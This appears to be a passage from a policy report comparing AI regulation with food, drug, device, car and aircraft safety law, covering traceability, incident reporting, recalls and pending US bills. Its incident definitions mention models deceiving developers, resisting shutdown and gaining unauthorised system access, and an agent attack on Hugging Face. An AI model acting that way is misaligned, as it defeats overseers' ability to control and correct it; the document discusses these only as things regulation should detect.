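The June order took two products away from their customers overnight, with no rules on notice or repair. Product safety law has such rules for food, medicines, cars and aircraft, and they apply even when nothing crosses a border. Identifiers and sales records show where a product came from and where it went. Regulators learn from incident reports that it may be hurting people, and a recall gets it repaired or removed. These methods have all been in use long enough for lawmakers to see how well they work.

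### Identifying food, devices and drugs

Since 2005, EU food law has required every food business to be able to tell officials which businesses supplied its ingredients and which businesses bought its products. Lawyers call this "one step back, one step forward". No company needs to know the whole chain, because officials can follow it from one company to the next. The rule doesn't cover sales to consumers, so a supermarket doesn't have to record who bought a lettuce.

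In May 2011, a strain of *E. coli* began to spread in Germany, making nearly 4,000 people ill and killing more than 50. Officials first blamed Spanish cucumbers and did not identify the real source, sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, until 10 June. When people near Bordeaux also fell ill, investigators traced both supply chains back. On 5 July the European Food Safety Authority reported that the chains met at one lot of fenugreek seeds from Egypt. Investigators used records to find the seeds, but only after medical investigation had shown which food to trace.

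The rule doesn't generally require a company to record which incoming batch went into which outgoing product, a gap that matters for AI. A bakery may therefore know its two flour suppliers and all the shops it sells to, but not which supplier's flour went into Tuesday's bread.

Medical devices carry more exact labels. In the United States, a unique device identifier has one part for the model and another for the individual unit or batch, such as a serial or lot number. If a batch of pacemakers is faulty, a hospital that recorded the identifiers can find the affected patients. Congress asked for the system in 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the rule in 2013, and the last main deadlines passed in 2022.

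Tracing individual packages of medicine is taking about as long. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act dates from 27 November 2013 (Faegre Drinker, *FDA Grants Small Dispensers More Time but Nobody Else*). Each package carries a barcode containing its product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, and manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange this data electronically (Freyr Solutions, *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*). A pharmacist who doubts a package can check its number with the manufacturer.

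The full requirements took effect in November 2023, ten years after the Act, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. The industry still wasn't ready, and FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) describes a further year for companies to install their systems and fix faults. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now gives small pharmacies until 27 November 2027, fourteen years after the Act. A pharmacy counts as small if its owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that smaller pharmacies have had particular trouble because they have less money for the systems that exchange and check the data.

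### Would the same identifiers work for models?

The food rule suits AI supply chains because it requires each company to identify only its direct suppliers and customers, and most companies know little about the chain beyond them. In the gas case, the property manager would name the software company, which would name the specialist firm, which would name the developer. If each had a day to answer, an official could reach the developer in three days.

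Tracing a published model forward to the firms that use it is harder. If the developer found a dangerous flaw, it couldn't give officials a list of firms to warn. The rule would work in both directions only for served models and for copies that a developer supplies under contract.

Like the bakery, a software company that uses three models could name all three suppliers without knowing which model handled the tenant's message. An AI version of the rule would therefore have to require companies to link each output to a model version.

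The two-part device identifier is a useful pattern for that link. One part could name the model and its version, and the other could give the hash of the exact file. For an application such as the repair desk, the record would also need a hash of the instructions the software company gave the model, because changing them can matter as much as changing the model.

Serial numbers work less well for AI models. If the same serial number appears on medicine packages in Boston and Denver, at least one package is probably fake, but copies of a model's file can be in both cities and be equally genuine. Marked copies like Mistral's can serve as serial numbers when a developer shares a model with a few partners, but not when it publishes the file.

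AI tracing probably would not also take fourteen years to build, since nobody has to print barcodes or buy scanners, and software can create most of the records. A few large cloud hosts could start early and cover a large share of use. But the drug law's slowest participants were small pharmacies, and small modifiers and application builders may be just as slow. The food rule took only three years from adoption to application, partly because it let companies keep their records in any form. Legislators who want to move quickly could first require records in any form and add a common electronic format later.

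### How regulators learn about harm from medicines

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting evidence after a medicine goes on sale. In the United States, a drug manufacturer must report any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it. Device manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, and five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths linked to devices. Doctors and patients can also report problems but usually don't have to.

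A single report rarely proves that a drug caused the harm, since people who take medicines are often ill already. Regulators therefore look for patterns. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4.

Liver failure is four times as common among reports about this drug as among reports about the others. This gives the regulator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug quadruples the risk.

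Most side effects never reach the database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in the journal *Drug Safety* in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. For serious side effects of particular drugs, the figure was still 85%. If 94% go unreported, six reports stand for about

6 ÷ 0.06 = 100 cases.

But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the same six reports could represent anywhere from 33 to 300 cases. Regulators can therefore use the reports to find problems but can't use them to work out how many people were harmed.

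Companies that have a legal deadline do better, though some still report late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million reports that device manufacturers sent the FDA between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and about 9% arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event.

Reports also help fewer people if they stay secret. For two decades the FDA let some device manufacturers report certain incidents in summaries that did not appear in its public database. After Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this in 2019, the agency ended the programme and published more than five million of the reports. Until then, a surgeon who searched the public database could have underestimated a device's problems.

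### What AI developers have to report

AI laws have borrowed the idea of incident reports, with deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
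| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious incidents to which the model led, directly or indirectly | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
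| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Developers of designated models, including some modifiers | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, theft of weights, near misses | US Secretary of Commerce | 7 days; faster for an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm |

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, access to or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would speed up reports but not produce many more. Since California decided that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet its threshold, New York might well reach the same conclusion about a similar attack.

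The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories must also send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years. The final report includes an analysis of the cause, with the inputs and outputs involved, so somebody must have kept those inputs and outputs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to track such information before an incident, because it is easily lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

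The gas explosion shows how far the definitions differ. California and New York would not require a report on one injured neighbour. Under the EU Code, serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the model caused it only indirectly. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, its developer would have 15 days to report after learning of the model's involvement. But the developer might never find out, because nobody in the chain has a clear duty to tell it.

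Drug safety law partly solves this problem by collecting reports from people who see the harm, such as doctors and hospitals. AI laws mostly bind the developer, which may be the last to learn of the harm. But signatories to the Code must look through police reports, news and social media, and tell modifiers, application builders and users how to report incidents. California and New York also let the public report incidents. Still, the neighbour would need to know that a frontier model was involved. A better rule would require the software company to report the injury to its model supplier, which would pass the report up the chain, much as a hospital reports a faulty device to its manufacturer.

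When a modified model causes harm, the developer may not be able to explain it. New York's governor therefore agreed that if an unrelated company has modified a model, a report about it may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to developers, but the modifier has the missing facts, and the memo places no matching duty on the modifier.

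#### The proposed federal duty

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, goes further in some ways. It would cover anyone who modifies a model enough to meet the Commerce Department's threshold. It would also require reports when nobody has been hurt, for instance when a model tries to resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system, or when only luck prevented a serious incident. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The penalty for a violation, such as a late report, would be up to $2 million a day.

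In return, the developer would get unusually strong protection. Nobody could use the report as evidence against it in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or punish it, except to punish it for breaking the reporting rules. Officials could still act on a report to prevent danger, and victims could sue if they found the evidence elsewhere. The protection should encourage honest reports, but if a report revealed that a developer had ignored its own safety rules, officials would have to prove this from other sources before they could punish it.

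*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, and that three of its four triggers required no harm. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. The database could collect many small problems that no mandatory rule covers, but experience with medicines suggests that a voluntary system would miss most of them.

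A shorter reporting deadline achieves little if the reporting period starts late. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the EU Code applied to the incident, the first report would have been due on 25 July. Under Moran's seven-day deadline, it would have been due on 27 July. Both periods would have started only at discovery, eleven days after the recorded attack began.

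Daniel Ho of Stanford University wants reporting to serve another purpose, learning about the technology as it develops, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would require many comparable reports. California's reporting threshold is high, so the state will probably receive too few reports to calculate anything like the ratio above. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires officials to anonymize and combine the information, so the public will learn very little from the summary if only two incidents qualify.

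### Recalling cars and grounding aircraft

When a car manufacturer finds a safety defect in the United States, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to the registered owners within 60 days and repair the cars for free. It then reports how many it has repaired. NHTSA's formula, set out in NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), is

completion rate = repaired vehicles ÷ (recalled vehicles − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

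Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, of which 5,000 have been scrapped or exported, and repairs 62,500:

62,500 ÷ 95,000 = 65.8%.

On average, about a third of the cars in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 stay on the road with a known defect, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). A manufacturer that lists more cars as unavailable raises its completion rate without making any more repairs, because those cars are left out of the calculation. NHTSA says it can't independently verify the manufacturers' figures.

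The rate varies from year to year. It was 61.5% for recalls from 2021 and 73.4% for those from 2024, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment are much lower, mostly below 30% between 2021 and 2024. This is mainly because states register cars, which gives manufacturers the owners' addresses, while most child seats are unregistered.

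Even car registers go out of date. Recalls of new cars, up to three years old, have a completion rate of about 87%, but owners sell their cars or move. In older recalls, as many as 30% of the unrepaired cars get a new owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its letters. NHTSA notes that e-mails to toll-road customers in Virginia about defective Takata airbags produced completion rates eight to ten times those of other methods. This is presumably because people keep their billing details up to date.

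Owners who get a recall letter can ignore it, because NHTSA can't force them to have the repair done. Australia was able to compel repairs during the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal into the car. It temporarily refused to register unrepaired vehicles and reached a completion rate of 99.9%.

Aviation routinely works this way. An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates an aircraft, and the aircraft may not fly in breach of it. After an Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude in October 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to fix the problem before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, and by 1 December Airbus said that fewer than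 100 were still waiting. Airlines finished so quickly because the authorities know who operates each aircraft and can ground it.

### Recalling a model

A served model is easier to recall than an aircraft because the developer can change it in one place for all customers, without relying on them to act on a recall notice. Car recalls are moving in this direction. Recalls that manufacturers could at least partly fix with over-the-air software updates covered about 6.8 million of the 29.4 million vehicles recalled in 2024, according to NHTSA. Operators of driverless taxis, including Waymo and Zoox, have also filed recalls of their driving systems.

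The ease of switching off a model also makes a recall disruptive for people who depend on it. A driver whose car is recalled can usually keep using it until the repair appointment. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, every customer lost them the same evening. If a hospital had built its patient messaging on one of them, losing it suddenly could have been more dangerous than the flaw.

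Recall law for served models therefore needs options besides leaving a model running or shutting it down. The developer could return to an earlier version, as the airlines did, or disable a single capability. The law could require the developer to keep a fallback version ready and to give advance notice when the danger allows. It should also require the developer to preserve the recalled version, because investigators and courts may need to test it.

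A repair can also create new problems. In CERRE's example of the hospital with two AI systems, an update that made one system more accurate disrupted the other. Replacing a car's airbag rarely affects its brakes, but further training can change a model's answers on any subject. After an urgent update, the developer would have to repeat its tests and tell customers what had changed.

When a developer supplies a model to run on customers' own servers, correcting a defect is more like recalling cars from a few known owners, and the contract can require each customer to prove it has installed the fix.

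With published weights, a recall can't work at all in the ordinary sense. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model and a recall reaches Australia's completion rate of 99.9%. That would leave

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 copies,

and any one of them could produce a million more. An unrepaired car doesn't multiply. Nobody could calculate the completion rate either, without a count of the copies. The owners' motives differ too. Almost nobody wants an airbag that explodes, whereas someone who downloaded a model because its safeguards are weak wants to keep the defect.

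Since August 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers have included the power to order model recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). An open-weight developer could obey such an order only by removing its download page, publishing a safer version and warning the users it can find. Repositories could stop offering the file, and cloud hosts could refuse to run copies with the same hash. These measures are more like ending sales than recalling a product, but they would still protect many ordinary users, who get their models from well-known sites and don't want to run a dangerous one.

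American law doesn't yet guarantee that developers can shut down even an unpublished model. SB 53 does not require them to keep the technical ability to do so, as the California Assembly noted while considering the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but developers could not truthfully promise to do this for a model they had published.

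### New uses, updates and misuse

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended use. An inspector can test, for example, whether a toaster makes toast without starting a fire. A general-purpose model is harder to assess this way because it has no fixed use, changes with every update, and can cause harm by doing exactly what a malicious user wants.

Regulators of medicines and chemicals have found ways to deal with the same difficulties. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions the regulator never approved them to treat. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that this accounted for about 21% of American prescriptions for common medicines. Regulators tolerate this practice partly because they keep collecting reports after approval, including reports about unapproved uses. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) takes a similar view of AI. It calls a finding that a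 model is safe an assessment rather than a scientific fact, and supports continued oversight after release.

EU chemicals law is an even closer match for models because it divides the work of foreseeing risks between manufacturers and their customers. The manufacturer of a hazardous substance describes the uses it has assessed and how to handle the substance safely. A customer who wants to use it differently can ask the manufacturer to assess the new use. Otherwise, the customer must generally assess the risks itself. In the gas case, the developer would list the uses it had tested. Sorting emergency messages would probably not be on the list, so the software company would have to test the model for that purpose before selling the assistant.

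Updates are harder to reconcile with the methods used for medicines, because an approved drug normally stays the same for years. Suppose a model's users file 48 reports of one type of failure in a year, and the developer releases a new version about every six weeks. Each version then gets about six reports, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. Analysts could combine reports across versions, but would miss a fault that one update introduced. They would need both the model family and the exact version in every report, which few users could supply unless the product attached them automatically.

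The best precedent for addressing misuse is the regulation of chemicals that can be made into bombs. Since 2021, EU rules have required sellers of certain explosives ingredients to check some customers' identities and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These ingredients include some fertilisers, which aren't defective and which most farmers buy for honest reasons, so the rules concentrate on unusual buyers. A developer or host can watch for suspicious use of a model it serves in much the same way, and can see more than a fertiliser dealer, who learns nothing about what happens after the sale.

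But a bomb-maker has to buy more fertiliser for each new bomb, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without going back to the developer. The developer therefore has its best chance to prevent foreseeable misuse before it publishes the weights.

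## Permission to release: approval, standards, audits and emergency orders

Nobody can recall a model once others have copied its weights, so several members of Congress want the government to have some control before release. They propose different powers. Under prior approval, no developer may release a model until a regulator agrees. Under mandatory standards, an agency sets requirements for models and can block any that fall short. An audit rule lets the developer write its own safety plan but requires an outsider to check it. An emergency order stops a single model that the government considers dangerous, usually after people have started using it.

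Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 March, but the regulator's tests won't be finished until 1 May.

| Power | Who has to prove what | What happens on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The model waits |
| Standards with a power to block | The developer, that it met the standard; the regulator, that it has grounds to block | Release, unless the law makes the developer wait for the tests |
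| Audit of the developer's plan | The auditor or regulator, that the plan is weak or the company broke it | Release |
| Emergency order | The government, that the danger justifies the order | Release, and the model stays available until the government acts |

Khan's critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework shows how much the last column matters. The proposal centres on a compulsory evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

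### Approval of drugs and aircraft

American drug law once had a similar weakness. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had missed a deadline, the company could have started selling the drug. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects.

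In 1962 Congress required the FDA to actively approve a new drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove that the drug was both safe and effective. After a 60-day initial check, the FDA now aims to decide on standard new drugs within ten months and priority ones within six. If the FDA misses its target, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug, but it may begin human trials 30 days after notifying the agency unless the agency puts them on hold. AI law could copy this split. A developer could give a few named partners a supervised preview unless the regulator objected, but it would need approval to release the model publicly or publish its weights. The preview would have to stay small, though. While Kelsey was holding up thalidomide's approval at the FDA, its manufacturer gave it to about 20,000 Americans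 through doctors as an investigational drug, and at least 17 children were born with defects.

Drug law also offers a workable way to handle updates. A manufacturer needs prior approval for a major change to how it makes an approved drug. Before a moderate change, it must give notice and, in some cases, wait 30 days. It lists minor changes in an annual report. A model's developer could similarly report a small bug fix afterwards but wait for approval before adding a new ability to control computers.

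Aircraft approval takes longer. A manufacturer must show that its design meets published airworthiness standards before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in 2003 and received it in 2011. Approval of the 737 MAX, a change to an existing design, took about five years.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased how far a new flight-control system could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA's safety engineers didn't learn of the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An approval can therefore provide little assurance of safety if the product changes after the tests and nobody tells the evaluators.

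FAA engineers had established ways to test a wing or an engine, but no comparable test shows that a frontier model is safe. An AI regulator would therefore have to exercise more judgement, and developers would have more reason to dispute its decisions.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills and drafts are circulating, but Congress has not agreed on which ideas to adopt, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill might need support from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

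In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws.

#### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

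Schiff argues that a company that spends on safety when its rivals don't may fall behind them. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he blames the profit motive and a "collective action problem" across the industry. A licence would hold every covered company to the same rule. It would also make a second party accountable, because an official who approved a dangerous model would have to explain why.

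Two other proposals would also require government permission before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would license the company as well as the model. Broadband Breakfast reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more and renew the approval every ten years, and that high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities. A vote in Congress is a strange way to judge technical competence, and it would give a company's political friends and enemies great influence over the decision.

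#### The SAFE AI Act: federal standards and a power to block

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The burden would therefore be split between the developer, who would have to meet the standards, and the Secretary, who would have to justify a block.

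CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but the standards would be delayed by 18 months, until about September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

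In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process and civil penalties but do not say whether a release must wait if the evaluator is late. They are still asking for comments on the text, so they could settle this. The draft's liability clause would add accountability to victims, which a licence alone does not provide.

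#### The FRONTIER Act: independent verifiers

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. It leaves the release decision with the developer and places more duties on companies that earn and spend more. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

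| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Published safety framework, registration, annual outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

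The annual audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The verifier has the broader job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it can't block the model but must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

"Good enough" has an unusual definition. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and has a 1 in 250 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage:

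$1 trillion ÷ 250 = $4 billion a year in expected damage.

The model would pass. For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe reactor core damage below about 1 in 10,000 a year. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or how to weigh deaths against money.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that companies with a strong incentive to release a model would do this calculation themselves. A verifier would check the very large developers' answers, so the objection applies more strongly to smaller ones.

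The bill's emergency power, its most carefully written part, would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so together they could last 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

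Lutnick's June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, which is within the bill's time limit for a provisional order. But the bill would have required Lutnick to give his reasons, state what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and send a copy to Congress. It would also forbid federal officials to use any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary might still repeat the June order under export law, because Lutnick's stated ground was foreign military intelligence.

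The word "imminent" may limit a secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53, which covers foreseeable and material risks. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A court would probably expect something more urgent, but the text doesn't clearly require it. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's own proposal has a similar threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

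The Institute for Law & AI had said that Congress should not pass the sponsors' June draft, which it thought overrode too much state law and gave federal officials too little power. In July, the institute's Charlie Bullock called the revised bill, H.R. 9925, by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he still saw flaws, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits, worried that the July bill might stop states from imposing new duties like those in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws before the federal replacements were ready.

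Trahan's November revision mostly answers that worry, because it would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It still relies on verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on, and as of 26 November Trahan had published a summary but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

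#### The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown only

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its AI system, but would not regulate the decision to release it. Homeland Security would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Companies would also have to be able to shut their systems down and would have 15 days to report an incident to Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

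The bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran may not deal with either the Hugging Face attack or the danger from Anthropic's two models, though its sponsors say in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that it deals with both. They say Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" for the two models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test, mostly with a prototype that OpenAI never offered to anyone.

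The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means an individual model, the law would cover no model until the year after its release, so it would not have covered Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when Lutnick acted. If it means a product line such as Claude, Fable 5 would probably qualify. Under either reading, a model that its developer gives away might never reach $500 million. The sponsors could fix most of these problems by dropping the revenue test and covering unreleased models.

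State lawmakers could act first. California's governor has recommended emergency shutdown orders and continuous oversight by independent evaluators, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. These recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

### Voluntary reviews and China's filing system

Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, uses none of the four powers. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes reviews that companies can choose to join. Officials may learn about a dangerous ability before the public can use it. But developers can legally refuse to take part, and those that do take part can release their models before the review is finished.

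Later that month, though, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Developers would then have a statute they could cite in court.

Since August 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials call this filing, but it works like approval because a company may not launch until the filing is complete. The administration had listed 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

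The applicant has to produce the evidence. A national standard requires it to show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a high score reflects compliance with censorship as well as safety. The rules apply only to companies that offer their service to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use or most exports.

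Unlike the American bills, China's system requires an app that uses a filed model to display the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on its product page. Under this rule, the property manager in the gas case could have looked up which model the repair-desk assistant used. The filing number would not show which version handled the tenant's message, but it would give an investigator a place to start.

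| Design | Who decides on release | Internal use | Records of use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approval depends on release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, if the model meets the standards and Commerce doesn't block it | Tests before use | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Safety framework and emergency orders | No duty on customers, hosts or deployers |
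| FRONTIER Act, November | Developer, unless Commerce blocks the model | Adds disclosure and audits of self-improvement | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer, unless Homeland Security orders a shutdown | Not covered | Developer preserves weights and telemetry |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer | Only if the developer volunteers | None |
| China's filing system | Cyberspace Administration | Not covered | App displays the model's name and number |

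The last column shows that these designs would do little for traceability. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing it, through its rule on modifications. Publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report. Officials would therefore know that the weights were public, but not who had them. The bill would also create a public register of developers and leave states free to regulate deployers and users.

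The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computation used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the computation used to train the original. If it must, the small specialist firm in the gas case could have the same reporting duties as a frontier developer. If not, the firm has no duties under the bill, however much it changes the model.

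An approval system could easily do better, because applicants will accept conditions to get approval. Aviation authorities certify the design of an aircraft and also register each individual aircraft and its owner. A licence for a served model could similarly require the developer to keep custody records, pass an identifier through hosts and resellers, and make every application state which model it contains.

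### Delay and too few evaluators

A drug company can usually sell an approved product for years, but a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a year-long review would often end after the model had become obsolete. The review would also delay benefits, including defensive uses such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

Much of this delay is avoidable. Evaluators working inside a company, as the SAFE draft proposes, could start testing during training, and only major updates would need a new decision. But a short deadline helps only if the agency can meet it.

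Suppose six companies each submit eight models or major updates a year, and each review takes ten evaluators six weeks. The agency would need

6 × 8 × 10 × 6 = 2,880 person-weeks,

or 64 evaluators working 45 weeks a year. With 30 evaluators, it could finish 22 of the 48 reviews. Under prior approval, the other 26 models would wait. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could release them without a finished evaluation.

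*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. The bill creates the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a line of its definitions, and the sponsors' summary has no section on staff or money. The official would still have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. Khan's critique cites a discouraging precedent, a law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents companies had to report.

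Verifiers could relieve the agency of much of the testing. That is a good reason to use them, but it creates another problem.

### Regulators and verifiers who depend on the industry

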